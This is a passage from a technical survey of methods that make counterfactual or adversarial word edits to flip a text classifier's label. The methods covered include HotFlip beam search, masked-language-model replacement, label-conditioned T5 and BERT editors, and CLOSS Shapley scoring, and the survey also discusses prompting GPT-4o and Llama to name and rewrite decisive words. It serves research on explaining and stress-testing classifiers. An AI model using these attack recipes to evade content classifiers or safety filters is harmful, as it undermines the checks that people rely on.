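"Dull" contributes most of the negative score, but it lies on the flat part of the curve, where a small change to its embedding barely changes the score. Suppose the language model's suggested replacement is "clever", with an embedding of 1. Replacing "dull" raises the total to 1.41 and flips the label. Replacing "slow" raises it only to −0.61, so a method that followed the gradient would replace "slow" first and need a second edit.

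Ranking words by gradient would give the right order if replacements could change an embedding only slightly. Raising the embedding by 0.6 adds 1.75 to the score for "slow" but only 0.24 for "dull". Gradient ranking may therefore suit attacks that use near-synonyms better than counterfactuals, which often need a word's opposite.

### From pieces to words

When a classifier splits a word into subwords, each piece gets its own gradient or attention score. Editing only one piece can produce a non-word, so methods often merge the scores first. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) average the gradients of a word's pieces. Betti and colleagues take the highest score instead, to avoid splits that readers can't interpret.

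The method of combining subword scores can change how words rank. Suppose "loss" scores 0.2, "##less" scores 0.8 and the single token "dull" scores 0.6. Averaging gives "lossless" 0.5, which ranks it below "dull", while taking the maximum gives "lossless" 0.8, which ranks it first. Adding the scores gives 1.0, which makes sense for Integrated Gradients and SHAP because their scores are shares of a total. Leave-one-out can avoid combining scores by removing the whole word at once.

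Skipping split words is simpler, but it prevents the attack from editing some useful words. When Li and colleagues skipped them in Yelp reviews, the classifier's accuracy under attack was 7.1%, compared with 5.1% when the attack could edit every word. The attack also changed slightly more of each text when it skipped split words.

### Scored positions against random ones

To show how much the scores contribute, the table compares edits at positions chosen by score with edits at random positions on several tasks. IMDB contains film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and Newsgroups contains online discussion posts. RACE contains multiple-choice questions about passages, and MNLI contains sentence pairs to be classified by their logical relation. Yoo and colleagues took their synonyms from WordNet and HowNet.

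| Test | Scoring rule | Success, scored / random | Text changed, scored / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, IMDB | gradient norm | 100% / 100% | 17.3% / 25.7% |
| Ross and colleagues, Newsgroups | gradient norm | 99.2% / 96.8% | 26.1% / 37.8% |
| Ross and colleagues, RACE | gradient norm | 91.5% / 79.9% | 33.1% / 44.0% |
| Bhan and colleagues, IMDB | attention | 96.2% / 92.0% | 4.2% / 9.4% |
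| Yoo and colleagues, Yelp, WordNet | unknown-word token | 55.3% / 53.9% | 9.0% / 11.2% |
| Yoo and colleagues, Yelp, HowNet | unknown-word token | 92.3% / 72.3% | 4.7% / 7.5% |
| Li and colleagues, MNLI | mask token | 91% / 76% | 8.8% / 12.2% |

The success rates for MNLI follow from the classifier's accuracy, which was 85.1% before the attack. Accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words and to 20.2% when it took words in random order. The attack was least effective when it started with the least important words, leaving accuracy at 27.2% after changing 15.0% of the text.

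Choosing positions by score led to smaller edits in every test, but its effect on the success rate varied from nothing to 20 percentage points. A likely reason is that good positions raise the success rate mainly when the limit on changes is tight. Ross and colleagues let their method mask up to 55% of a text in each of three rounds. On film reviews, a search that starts in the wrong places can continue until the label flips, so poor positions lead to extra edits. On RACE, which is harder, the search more often reached its limit before the label flipped. Li and colleagues restrict their attack to a set share of the words, and Yoo and colleagues required each altered text to stay very similar to the original, so edits in the wrong places can use up the changes allowed before the label flips.

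The two comparisons that involve counterfactuals are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. Ross and colleagues train a language model called T5 to refill masked passages, and they use the gradient norm to choose what to mask both during this training and during the final edits. They describe the version with random masking as a change to the training, so some of the improvement may come from a better-trained editor rather than from better positions in the text being explained.

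Bhan and colleagues' figures come from 100 tuning runs of 20 reviews each. Other settings also varied between runs, so the runs that chose positions at random may have differed from the attention runs in other ways. The reduction in edits is large and significant at the 1% level, but the rise in success is significant only at the 10% level. They also report 95.6% success with 4.4% of the text changed for SHAP, almost the same as for attention. However, in their appendix they list only random positions and attention as options for these runs and say they left SHAP out because it was too slow, so it is unclear where the SHAP figures come from.

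Yoo and colleagues ran the most controlled test, keeping the replacement words, the limits and the search fixed and changing only the order of the positions. They attacked classifiers with synonyms, which should favour the gradient if the argument about small moves holds in practice. Yet ranking positions by deleting words or replacing them with an unknown-word token did at least as well as ranking by gradient norm in 12 of 15 settings. In one test on SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, the gradient order succeeded on 68.4% of inputs, compared with 82.6% for random order and 84.8% for deletion. The gradient did need far fewer queries, averaging 189 per success in the HowNet test on Yelp, compared with 364 for deletion.

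Switching from one reasonable rule to another can also change how much text must be masked. When Betti and colleagues replaced Integrated Gradients with SHAP on 100 Yelp reviews, the share they had to mask fell from 17.2% to 9.3%. The two rules gave similar results on their three other datasets.

### Scoring once or after every edit

Every edit changes the context for the remaining words, so their original scores can become outdated. In "The plot was dull and tedious", leave-one-out initially gives both adjectives a score of 0. Once "clever" replaces "dull", removing "tedious" reduces the evidence for "negative" from 3 to 0, so the score for "tedious" rises to 3. A method that scored the words only once would still rank it at the bottom.

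Garg and Ramakrishnan, like Li and colleagues, score the words only once, which limits the number of forward passes leave-one-out needs. For a 200-word review with five edits, rescoring before each edit would take about 1,000 forward passes instead of 200. Rescoring with gradients would take only five backward passes, and Ross and colleagues allow for new gradients in each round. Bhan and colleagues recompute attention after each edit but advise against doing so with SHAP.

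The direct evidence for recomputing scores is weak. In Bhan and colleagues' trial runs, the success rate was 95.4% with recomputed scores and 93.6% with fixed scores, a difference that was not significant. The share of text changed was almost identical, at 5.8% and 5.9%.

Yoo and colleagues found a much larger difference on Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms. Ranking the words once with the unknown-word token led to changes in 9.0% of the words, while a greedy search, which tries every replacement at every position again after each edit, changed 4.8%. This difference can't be attributed to rescoring alone, because the greedy search also tests the actual replacements.

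A third method in the same experiment helps separate the two effects. It ranks the words only once, by the effect of hiding each word multiplied by the largest gain from any of its replacements. This method changed 6.1% of the words, about 70% of the way from the simple ranking to the greedy search. The proportion was about the same for the two other sources of synonyms. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from considering what could replace a word rather than from updating the scores. The method used 395 queries for each success, compared with 1,480 for the greedy search and 232 for the simple ranking.

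### Asking a language model to name the words

When the classifier is a large language model behind a paid interface, gradients are unavailable and SHAP is expensive. Tan and colleagues instead asked the model which words had led to its decision. They masked those words, asked the model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment reversed, and then had it classify the new text. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both now well behind the leading models, on 100 reviews from each of three datasets.

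Masking one word was enough to flip 62% to 82% of the product reviews and film-review sentences, depending on the model and the prompt. Masking three words was enough for 81% to 96%. For full IMDB reviews, which averaged 213 words, three words flipped 44% to 71% and five words flipped 68% to 80%.

Tan and colleagues also had the model write a counterfactual first and then choose the important words using both versions. This usually helped a little. For GPT-4o, the flip rate rose from 62% to 69% on the film-review sentences with one word, but only from 44% to 46% on IMDB with three words, a difference of two reviews.

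These flip rates don't show how well the models chose the words, because the experiment didn't compare them with randomly chosen words. The model could fill each gap with a short phrase, and the product reviews averaged only eleven words, so three gaps covered more than a quarter of the text. A capable writer could probably reverse the sentiment of many such reviews by replacing almost any three words. The IMDB results are more suggestive, since three words make up only 1.4% of an average review.

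*FitCF* (2025) warns that the words a language model names as important may be unfaithful, meaning they didn't drive its decision, or may not appear in the text at all. Its method takes the important words from a BERT classifier's attribution scores and uses a large language model only to rewrite the text around them. This makes sense when BERT is the classifier under study, but if the labels come from the large language model, BERT's scores describe a different classifier.

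## How a masked language model proposes the new word

Suppose a method has decided to edit "dull" in "The plot was dull". It hides the word and gives a masked language model the text "The plot was ___". BERT returns a probability for each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The method keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, puts each one in the gap, runs the classifier on the resulting texts and keeps the best:

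$$w^* = \arg\max_{w \in C_k} \; s(x_{i \to w}), \qquad C_k = \text{the } k \text{ tokens with the highest } p(w \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with position $i$ hidden, $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with token $w$ in that position, and $s$ is the classifier's score for the label the method is aiming for. In the invented example, with made-up probabilities, the candidates look like this:

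| Word in the gap | Probability from BERT | Classifier's score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 0.12 | −0.9 | negative |
| thin | 0.07 | −2.1 | negative |
| bright | 0.004 | 0.6 | positive |
| superb | 0.003 | 1.1 | positive |
| ##gem | almost 0 | −0.3 | negative |

With $k = 2$, the method tries only "simple" and "thin", and neither flips the label. "Thin" scores slightly below the original −2.0. With a large enough $k$, the method also tries "bright" and "superb", and it picks "superb" because it scores higher. The fragment "##gem", HotFlip's first choice, never reaches the classifier because it can't follow the complete word "was" in normal English.

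The language model's probabilities determine only which replacement words are tested on the classifier. They don't affect the choice among those words, so a word ranked 200th can be chosen over the word ranked first.

If no replacement flips the label, Garg and Ramakrishnan keep the word that most reduces the probability of the old label, then move on to the next position. With $k = 2$, this would leave "simple" in the text, since it lowers the probability of "negative" from 88% to 71%. If a later edit flips the label, the final text has two changes, although "superb" alone would have flipped it.

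Methods also differ when several words flip the label. Garg and Ramakrishnan choose the text whose meaning is closest to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder. That suits an attack, which has to preserve the meaning. Li and colleagues stop at the first word that works. Bhan and colleagues look for counterfactuals, and they pick the text with the highest value of

$$p(y' \mid x') - \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \cos(x, x')\bigr)$$

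where $p(y' \mid x')$ is the classifier's probability for the target label and the cosine compares sentence embeddings of the two texts. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.3$, a drop of 0.1 in cosine similarity costs as much as losing 1.5 percentage points of probability, so the classifier's output usually decides. They also require the target label to win by a margin, which for two labels means a probability of at least 0.65. In the example "superb" passes with 0.75, but "bright" narrowly fails with 0.646.

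### Hiding the old word or leaving it visible

Li and colleagues give BERT the complete sentence, without masking the word they want to change, and read its predictions at that word's position. This works because BERT learned to make predictions at unmasked positions too. When Devlin and colleagues trained it, they left a tenth of the tokens it had to predict unchanged and replaced another tenth with random tokens.

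Leaving the word visible preserves information about its meaning. Li and colleagues give the example "I like the cat". If "cat" is masked, "dog" fits just as well. If "cat" is visible, the predictions stay closer to the original meaning. One of their attacks changed "i highly recommend it" to "i inordinately recommend it", which flipped the classifier's label for a film review from positive to negative. Leaving words visible also requires less computation, since one forward pass of BERT gives candidates for every position, whereas masking takes a separate pass for each.

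Leaving the original word visible may not be much of a disadvantage for counterfactuals, even though BERT may well suggest "boring" and "tedious" when "dull" is visible. When Pope and Fern removed the meaning-preserving filters from both attacks, the one that leaves words visible failed less often in all four comparisons. The difference was large only for film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier (RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT), where it failed on 6.3% of inputs and the masking attack failed on 16.6%. The two attacks also score positions and handle subwords differently, so the visible word may not be the cause. But a visible word could plausibly do little harm, because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and, as Li and colleagues note, BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Leaving "good" visible may therefore make "bad" more likely as well.

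Another option is to keep the old word and add a gap beside it. For example, "The plot was ___ dull" could become "The plot was hardly dull". Garg and Ramakrishnan tested such insertions in their attack. On 24.3% of the film-review sentences used to test a BERT classifier, replacement alone failed but choosing between replacement and insertion at each position succeeded.

### How many candidates to try

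A small $k$ keeps the text natural but may leave out every word that would flip the label. Raising $k$ includes more of those words but requires more forward passes. Bhan and colleagues note that it also brings in tokens with low contextual plausibility, which can produce grammatical errors and text unlike anything the classifier was trained on. They use $k = 50$, as do Garg and Ramakrishnan. If $k$ covered the whole vocabulary, the language model would have no effect and the classifier would have to score all 30,000 swaps, including word fragments such as "##gem".

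In the example, setting $k$ to 333, about 1% of the vocabulary, is certain to include "superb". Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 333 tokens can have a probability of 0.003 or more. "Superb" could easily be outside the top 50, though.

Li and colleagues found that their attack succeeded more often as $k$ grew, while the similarity in meaning between the original and altered texts fell by less than 2%. This small drop is reassuring for an attack, but sentence similarity is weak evidence that the new word fits.

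A fixed $k$ also doesn't adjust to how predictable the gap is. In "The plot was dull from start to ___", almost any reader would write "finish" or "end", so the 50th candidate is probably absurd, but in "The plot was ___" it may be good. Li and colleagues tried dropping candidates below a probability threshold. On film reviews, this reduced the average number of classifier queries only from 454 to 440 and slightly weakened the attack, with the classifier's accuracy under attack rising from 11.4% to 12.4%. Both Ross and colleagues and Betti and colleagues combine a fixed $k$ with top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and then draws from them at random. A predictable gap therefore gets fewer candidates than an open one.

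### Why fitting words tend to keep the old label

A more basic problem than the size of $k$ is that a masked language model looks for words that suit the surrounding text, and the surrounding text usually supports the old label. Suppose "The plot was ___" comes at the end of a hostile review. The probability of each word is an average over the sentiments the sentence could have:

$$p(w \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) \; p(w \mid y, x_{\setminus i})$$

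Suppose the rest of the review makes a negative sentence 95% likely, and "superb" has a probability of 0.06 if the sentence is positive and almost 0 if it is negative. Its overall probability is then about 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003. "Superb" fits naturally at the end of a positive sentence, but the model ranks it low because the rest of the review makes a positive sentence unlikely. The probability is usually even lower in longer texts, since they contain more evidence for the old label.

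Garg and Ramakrishnan suspected that BERT's replacements are less effective when the classifier is also built on BERT. They compared these replacements with those of TextFooler, an earlier attack that takes synonyms from a fixed table of word embeddings. BERT's replacements reduced accuracy more than TextFooler's in 13 of 14 tests against two older kinds of network, but in only one of seven against a BERT classifier. They attribute this difference to the classifier and the language model having the same weights before the classifier was trained. Words to which the language model assigns high probability might barely change the classifier's internal representation of the text.

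Li and colleagues' results are evidence against this as a general rule. They also used BERT to attack BERT classifiers, and beat TextFooler on all four of their review and news datasets. TextFooler's clumsier synonyms may instead have confused the BERT classifier because they didn't fit the context. In one of Garg and Ramakrishnan's examples, TextFooler turned "we had perfect service" into "we assumed faultless services".

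If the method could fix the label in advance and use $p(w \mid y', x_{\setminus i})$, the probability of "superb" would rise from 0.003 to 0.06.

### Conditioning on the target label

Ross and colleagues approximate this probability by training T5, a gap-filling language model, to restore hidden words in reviews. They write each review's label in front of the masked text, so T5 learns that "dull" tends to fill gaps in texts marked negative and "superb" in texts marked positive. To make a counterfactual, they hide the important words of a new review, write the opposite label at the front, and have T5 fill the gaps.

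T5 is trained with labels that match the surrounding text, but during editing it is given a label that contradicts that text. If T5 could infer the sentiment from the visible words during training, it could learn to ignore the label. Ross and colleagues hide 20% to 55% of the tokens, chosen by their importance to the classifier, which probably removes enough evidence of the sentiment to make the label useful.

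They tested the value of the labels on IMDB film reviews by leaving them out of one or both stages:

| Label during training | Label during editing | Flip rate | Text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 99.4% | 36.9% |
| no | yes | 99.7% | 36.2% |
| yes | no | 99.9% | 32.7% |
| yes | yes | 100% | 17.3% |

Nearly every version flipped the label, so they differed mainly in how much of the text they changed. Adding the label only during editing made almost no difference, presumably because T5 had not been trained to use it. Using the label in both training and editing reduced the amount of text changed by more than half.

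The same experiments show that the benefit comes more from the labels than from practice on film reviews. T5 with no extra training changed 36.0% of the text, about the same as T5 trained on film reviews without labels. Bhan and colleagues, who don't use labels, found something similar with a BERT-type model. Further training on the classifier's own kind of text barely changed the success rate (94.8%, compared with 94.6% without it) and brought the edited texts slightly closer in meaning to the originals (an average similarity of 94.4%, compared with 93.3%). Training without labels teaches a model how film reviewers write, so it still continues a hostile review in a hostile way.

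The training labels can be the true ones or the classifier's predictions. Ross and colleagues tried both on IMDB, and the edits changed 18.5% of the text when T5 was trained with true labels and 17.3% when it was trained with predicted ones. Their classifier was right on 95.9% of test reviews, so the two sets of labels were nearly the same. The choice could matter more for a less accurate classifier, because T5 would learn which words the classifier associates with each class only if it were trained with the predicted labels.

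Betti and colleagues apply the same idea to BERT in a method called RELITC. They put "positive:" or "negative:" in front of the text and train BERT to restore the hidden words. For comparison, they give ordinary BERT the same prefixes without the extra training. OLID is a set of tweets labelled offensive or not, and CallMe is a set labelled sexist or not.

| Dataset | Flip rate, ordinary / trained BERT | Text changed, ordinary / trained BERT |
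|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 74.3% / 94.3% | 20.8% / 12.4% |
| OLID | 61.4% / 99.8% | 33.4% / 20.4% |
| Yelp sentences | 89.4% / 97.0% | 20.8% / 15.0% |
| CallMe | 43.0% / 78.4% | 30.6% / 29.0% |

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of training on the right kind of text, but the results of Ross and colleagues suggest that the labels had the larger effect. Ordinary BERT did best on the Yelp sentences, which average eight words. That fits the idea that surrounding text holds the method back, since a short sentence has little of it.

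Label conditioning requires enough examples of the target class. Only 15% of the CallMe tweets are labelled sexist. The trained BERT succeeded on 97.2% of the tweets it had to make non-sexist but only 75% of those it had to make sexist, and Betti and colleagues suggest that the imbalance weakened its training.

### Moving the embeddings before choosing words

Pope and Fern push the language model towards the target label without training it on labels. They change the embeddings of the text until the classifier favours the target label, then let a language model turn the altered embeddings back into words. The first step minimises

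$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(e'), y'\bigr) + \sum_{j} |e'_j - e_j|$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the classifier's loss for the target label $y'$. The original embeddings are $e$ and the altered ones are $e'$. The second term penalises every change, so most embeddings do not change.

In the earlier example, "The plot was dull", the gradient of the score was (1.5, 0.5) at "dull" and (0.3, −0.2) at "plot". The gradient of the loss for "positive" is this gradient multiplied by −0.88, since the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.88. Its absolute values are therefore 1.32 and 0.44 at "dull", and 0.26 and 0.18 at "plot". Moving any number in an embedding by a small amount adds that same amount to the penalty, so a move lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty only where the gradient's absolute value is larger than 1. At the start, only the first number in the embedding of "dull" meets this condition.

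As that number rises from −1.0 towards the values for "bright" (0.9) and "superb" (1.2), the embedding no longer matches any real word. The network can still process it, and the language model's predictions at that position should shift towards positive words that fit the sentence. HotFlip uses the same gradient but switches directly to another token.

Pope and Fern take 30 optimisation steps. After each step, they add one candidate per position, the most probable token that is neither the original nor already on the list. Collecting candidates at every step makes the result less sensitive to where the optimisation stops.

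A language model's last layer, called the head, converts the network's internal vectors into token probabilities. Training BERT as a classifier changes those vectors, so the original head no longer matches them. Pope and Fern therefore retrain the head on the classifier's network, using the 1,000 texts they want to explain.

They tested both ideas on short IMDB reviews and on QNLI, a task in which the classifier decides whether a passage answers a question. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the perplexity:

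| Version | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | QNLI, RoBERTa | QNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.2% / 72.4 | 4.1% / 98.9 | 5.1% / 92.4 | 3.5% / 143 |
| No optimisation | 7.3% / 63.3 | 8.4% / 94.9 | 7.2% / 72.2 | 6.1% / 122 |
| Original head | 5.5% / 73.7 | 7.5% / 102 | 7.9% / 94.7 | 5.7% / 136 |

Without optimisation, the method failed more often but produced more natural text in all four settings. Pope and Fern explain that optimisation can produce embeddings unlike any the language model has processed, and they recommend skipping optimisation when natural text matters most.

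The version without optimisation also uses the original language model, so the missing optimisation doesn't account for all of its extra failures. On QNLI with RoBERTa, optimising the embeddings but keeping the original head gave more failures (7.9%) than not optimising (7.2%). Optimising the embeddings seems to help reliably only when the head can decode the result.

Pope and Fern also raised the number of candidates per position from 30 to 300, which cut failures on IMDB with RoBERTa from 4.2% to 0.4%. Their method uses a fixed number of classifier runs to estimate how useful each candidate is, so this also took ten times as many runs. Using the same larger number of runs to test the original 30 candidates more thoroughly only reduced failures to 2.1%. Many failures therefore happened because no available word could flip the label. But the extra candidates came from extra optimisation steps,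 and Pope and Fern give only failure rates for this test, so any loss of naturalness is unknown.

### Filling several gaps

When a text has several gaps, BERT gives a separate set of probabilities for each one, so filling them all at once can produce words that don't go together. In "The film is set in ___ ___", suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are the only options and are equally likely. BERT would give "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the first gap, and do the same for "York" and "Angeles" in the second. Choosing the two words separately would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time.

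Betti and colleagues avoid this by filling one gap, running BERT again on the new text, and repeating until no gaps remain. The order matters because early choices affect later ones, and five gaps can be filled in 120 different orders. They start with the gap where BERT is most certain, which they measure by entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_{w} p_i(w) \log p_i(w)$$

where $p_i(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ in gap $i$. Suppose a text reads "The plot was ___ from start to ___". If the second gap is "finish" with probability 0.9 and "end" with probability 0.1, its entropy is 0.33. If ten adjectives are equally likely in the first gap, its entropy is 2.30. The method fills in "finish" first and leaves the adjective until more of the sentence is in place.

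The benefit over filling the gaps from left to right was small. On Yelp reviews, which average 111 words, the fluency ratio improved from 1.075 to 1.046, where 1 means the edited text is as natural as the original. On the three datasets of shorter texts it changed by less than 0.02, and on one of them it got slightly worse. The flip rate fell slightly on all four datasets, with the largest drop on CallMe, from 81.5% to 78.4%. In preliminary tests on Yelp, starting with the least certain gap made the text less fluent, so the order has some effect. But Betti and colleagues also measured fluency with BERT, which may favour an order based on BERT's confidence.

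Ross and colleagues merge adjacent hidden tokens into a single gap for T5 to fill. T5 generates the missing text from left to right, so each new word depends on the ones before it. The replacement can be longer or shorter than the original. For example, "The plot was ___" could become "The plot was full of surprises", which BERT can't produce from a single gap.

T5 labels its answer for each gap with a numbered marker. When there were too many gaps, Ross and colleagues found that the output tended to break down after the 28th marker, with markers in the wrong order. They attribute this to T5's original training, which hid only 15% of the text, while their edits hide up to 55%. To reduce the number of gaps, they merge those that are only one or two tokens apart. If the output still breaks down, they keep the usable part, restore the original words in the remaining gaps, and continue from the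 three most promising texts.

### Words made of several pieces

BERT fills each gap with one token, so it can't use a single gap to suggest a word that its vocabulary splits into pieces. A word such as "lossless" needs two adjacent gaps, and the tokens that fill them have to form a real word.

When a word is split into pieces, Li and colleagues try combinations of BERT's candidates for each piece. If the word has $t$ pieces and BERT offers $k$ candidates for each, there are $k^t$ combinations, so a word of three pieces with 50 candidates each has 125,000. They join each combination into a word, use BERT to compute its perplexity and keep the $k$ with the lowest perplexity. Li and colleagues report that including split words raised the average time per film review only from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds, but Pope and Fern found that this part of the attack took too much computation to run on their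 data.

The reverse problem occurs when a fragment replaces a whole word. An ordinary masked language model rarely suggests a fragment there, but optimised embeddings can make fragments more likely. In one of Pope and Fern's counterfactuals, "I loved this mini series" became "I lovedoo mini series", because a fragment replaced "this" and joined onto "loved". In another, "this underrated movie" became "thisecrated movie", and that change alone made the classifier label an otherwise glowing review negative. Pope and Fern suggest that the method breaks up words because it cannot delete them. Allowing only whole-word tokens to replace whole words would prevent these errors, but it might also make the method fail more often.

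### Changing one opinion and leaving the others alone

A review can contain several opinions, and a fluent replacement may change the wrong one. Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, study classifiers that give a separate label to each feature of a product. In "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull", the battery gets a positive label and the screen a negative one. A counterfactual for the battery has to flip the first label and preserve the second:

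$$f(x', a^*) = y' \quad \text{and} \quad f(x', a_j) = y_j \;\text{ for every other feature } a_j$$

where $a^*$ is the feature whose label should change. Their method finds the phrase that expresses the opinion about that feature and rewrites only that phrase, for example changing "lasts all day" to "drains quickly". It then rejects any text that fails one of six checks. The target label must flip, the other labels must stay the same, and the text must be fluent, close in meaning to the original, only slightly changed and free of contradictions.

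An earlier method already limited the edit to one opinion phrase, using T5. The new part is the combination of checks, especially the requirement that other labels stay fixed. Rafiuddin and colleagues use masked-language-model replacement only as a baseline, not in their own method. The baseline showed its familiar weakness, scoring 84.7 out of 100 for fluency but flipping the target label in only 57.9% of cases. Swapping in words of opposite sentiment from a list flipped 76.4%, with a fluency score of 51.2. The full method flipped 92.4% and scored 91.8 for fluency.

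These flip rates are hard to interpret because they cover only texts that passed the filters, and a filter that requires a flip should leave only texts that flipped. The effect of removing one check is clearer. Without the check on other features, the flip rate rose slightly to 94.1%, but the share of texts whose other labels stayed the same fell from 91.1% to 69.6%.

Replacing a single word can also leave a sentence with two conflicting opinions about the same feature. Rafiuddin and colleagues give the example of "The trackpad is nice and smooth" becoming "The trackpad is poor and smooth". A classifier may well label the new sentence negative, but a coherent version would need to change both adjectives.

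## Finding the smallest set of changes that flips the label

Even a well-chosen replacement may leave the label unchanged. In "The plot was dull and tedious", one negative adjective may be enough for the classifier to label the sentence negative, so both may have to change to flip the label. If a longer review praises a film in six phrases, reversing one may only make the classifier less confident.

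Trying every combination of changes is impossible for all but the shortest texts. If each of a text's $W$ words can stay the same or change in $T$ ways, Yoo and colleagues count $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered texts. For a 60-word review with 30 candidates per word, that is about $10^{89}$. If only nine words may change, about $3 \times 10^{23}$ combinations remain. Choosing the nine positions in advance still leaves 26 trillion.

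Each method therefore tests a tiny fraction of the possible edits. It searches for a small set of changes but cannot guarantee that the set it returns is the smallest.

### HotFlip's beam search

A greedy search makes the best available swap, recomputes the scores and repeats. It can't reverse a bad first choice. Suppose a review scores −3.0, and any score above 0 means "positive". The best first swap raises the score to −1.4 and the runner-up raises it to −1.7. After the best first swap, the best next swap adds 1.0, so the greedy search reaches −0.4 and needs a third swap. After the runner-up, the best next swap adds 2.0, which raises the score to 0.3 and flips the label in two swaps.

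HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the $b$ best partial solutions at each step. With $b = 2$, it would keep both first swaps and find the two-swap solution. To compare sequences of swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues add up the gradient estimates for the individual swaps:

$$\text{score}(c_1, c_2, c_3) = \Delta_{c_1}(x_0) + \Delta_{c_2}(x_1) + \Delta_{c_3}(x_2)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original text, $x_1$ is the text after swap $c_1$, and $x_2$ is the text after $c_1$ and $c_2$. Each $\Delta$ is the single-swap estimate from earlier, computed with a new gradient for the current text. The second estimate therefore accounts for the first swap, but any errors in the estimates add up. The forward pass needed for each new gradient also gives the real loss, so a search could correct the running total without an extra forward pass.

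Each text in the beam needs one forward and one backward pass per step, so a search with beam width $b$ and up to $r$ swaps takes $O(br)$ of each. Computing the exact loss for every possible swap would take $O(brL|V|)$ forward passes, where $L$ is the length of the text and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a beam of 10, three swaps, 20 tokens and BERT's vocabulary of 30,522, the search takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes, while computing the exact losses would take about 18.3 million forward passes.

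In their experiments on news stories, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam of 10 and found greedy search less effective, especially when the attack had to make the classifier confident in the wrong label. To produce altered texts quickly for training a more robust classifier, they used an even simpler method, computing one gradient and making all the best-scoring changes at once. The full beam search still fooled the resulting classifier on 69% of texts, down from 98% for the original. They attribute this mainly to beam search being a stronger attack than the one used in training.

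To make the search work on subword tokens, Pope and Fern widened the beam from 10 to 100 and required all candidates produced from the same text to edit different positions. Without that rule, near-duplicates can fill the beam, because tokens with similar embeddings get similar estimates. The ten best swaps in a review might all replace "dull" with synonyms of "excellent", leaving no room in a beam of 10 for edits at other positions.

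Together these changes reduced failures on short IMDB reviews with a BERT classifier from 22.8% to 4.5%. Pope and Fern say the rule about positions made a substantial difference, but they don't report its effect separately from that of the wider beam. Beam width also matters when comparing studies. McAleese and Keane later ran Pope and Fern's HotFlip code with a beam of only 15 and let it change up to 30% of the tokens.

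### Scoring swaps by how well they combine

HotFlip scores each swap given the swaps already made, without accounting for later ones. Pope and Fern's method, CLOSS, estimates in advance how useful each swap is in combination with others. Their examples suggest why this could help. In one review, CLOSS changed "this looks like nothing" to "this hits like everything", and Pope and Fern remark that the effect of each change seems to depend on the other.

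CLOSS starts with the candidate words from its language model and treats each swap as a player in a game. It uses Shapley values, introduced earlier as a way to score the words of a text, but considers only sets of a fixed size. Let $V(L)$ be the increase in the target label's probability when the classifier reads the text with all the swaps in set $L$. The value of swap $s$ is then

$$\text{value}(s) = \bar{V}_{\text{with } s} - \bar{V}_{\text{without } s}$$

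The first term is the average of $V(L)$ over all sets of the fixed size that include $s$, and the second is the average over those that don't.

In an invented example, swaps A, B and C are at different positions, and their pairs have the values $V(AB) = 0.6$, $V(AC) = 0.2$ and $V(BC) = 0.1$.

| Swap | Average with it | Average without it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
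| B | (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| C | (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15 | 0.6 | −0.45 |

C has a negative value even though every pair containing it raises the target probability. With only two swaps allowed, including C means leaving out A or B, and either would have helped more. The values only rank the swaps against each other, and here they add up to zero.

Real texts have too many sets to test, so CLOSS samples them. It first discards all but the most important positions, keeping as many as it is allowed to change. For a 40-token review with a 15% limit, that is six positions. With $K = 30$ candidates at each, there are 180 swaps to score. Each sampled set contains half the permitted number of changes, in this case three, so one run of the classifier provides evidence about three swaps. Testing each swap $w = 5$ times on average therefore takes 180 × 5 / 3 = 300 runs. In general, if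 $C$ is the share of tokens that may change and $n$ is the length of the text, the number of runs is

$$\frac{w \cdot C n K}{0.5\, C n} = 2wK$$

The length and the limit cancel out, so the default settings need 300 runs for a text of any length.

Five tests per swap will rarely include any particular pair. In the 40-token example, a set that contains one swap has only a 1.3% chance of containing a given swap at another position, so the chance that the two appear together in at least one of five tests is about one in fifteen. The values therefore show which swaps tend to work well with others, but the search still has to find the pairs that depend on each other.

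That search starts from the unedited text. From each text in the beam, CLOSS makes $b = 15$ new ones, each adding one of the compatible swaps with the highest Shapley values. It runs the classifier on all the new texts and keeps the 15 with the highest score, which is the target label's probability minus the share of tokens changed. In a 60-token review, an extra swap must therefore raise the probability by more than about 1.7 percentage points to improve the text's score.

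The search adds one swap per round and stops at the first text that flips the label. It tests all its two-swap texts before any with three, so the result has the fewest changes of any successful text it tested. A text it never tested may flip the label with fewer changes.

Pope and Fern measured the contribution of the Shapley values by replacing them with a score for each position:

| Classifier and data | Failures, with / without Shapley values | Tokens changed, with / without |
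|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 4.2% / 9.4% | 3.1% / 5.7% |
| BERT, IMDB | 4.1% / 11.6% | 2.8% / 5.1% |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 5.1% / 7.3% | 3.3% / 5.1% |
| BERT, QNLI | 3.5% / 6.4% | 3.3% / 5.1% |

On IMDB with BERT, the version without the values still failed more often than the version with them as Pope and Fern widened the beam from 5 to 20, even when it used more queries.

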